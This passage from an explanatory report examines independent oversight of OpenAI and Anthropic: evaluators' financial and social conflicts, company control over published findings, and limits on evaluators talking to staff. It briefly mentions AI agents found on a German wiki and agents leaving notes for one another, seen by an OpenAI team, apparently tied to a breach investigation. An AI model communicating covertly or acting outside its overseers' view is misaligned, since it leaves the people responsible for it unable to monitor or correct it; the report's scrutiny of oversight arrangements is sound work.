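Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This is a serious conflict of interest, because Accenture could lose other business by writing a harsh report. In an open letter, evaluators argued that nobody with significant other business with a developer should do this work.

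METR has less money at stake. It took no fee for the breach investigation, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts. Anthropic has discussed similar pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. Self-funding removes the most obvious conflict of interest but limits the work to what donors will support.

Investigators can have social as well as financial ties to AI companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Social ties are hard to avoid while so few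 people can do this work. Anthropic's ability to withdraw access is a more important problem, and only a law or a contract with real penalties could fix it.

More evaluators would also give thieves more targets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March, costing it a large amount of credit for using public models, and tried but failed to reach its internal data in May. METR treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

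### Who controls the published findings

Amodei said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". However, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that both companies were still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October, according to two people familiar with the negotiations. Anthropic's position appeared to have shifted by 8 October.

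Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. New evaluators, who may be the most independent, therefore have the least freedom to publish. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports but said it would redact confidential information.

Apollo negotiated better terms than METR had for the breach. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's conditions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and list the questions it could not answer. Readers may still have to accept some findings without seeing the evidence, but they will know which ones.

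### Whether workers can talk to them

OpenAI's programme falls furthest short of employee-like access in its rules on talking to staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, according to Sydney Von Arx, who helped find the agents on the German wiki. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standard for such programmes and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

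Apollo can speak freely only to people on an approved list. If another employee contacts its team, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It can, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

Employees can be wrong, so a company may fairly want an evaluator to check a rumour before publishing it. That justifies limits on what Apollo publishes, but not on whom it may listen to. Staff already have cause to be nervous after OpenAI's disputed firings in the autumn. According to CNBC, Mikita Balesni, one of the three people dismissed, wrote that former colleagues feared searches of their personal phones.

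Evaluators need these conversations to find out which records to request. Suppose an engineer sees agents leaving notes for one another, as an OpenAI team did in May, and thinks managers have missed the danger. Under the current terms, an engineer who isn't on the list can't discuss it with Apollo in confidence.
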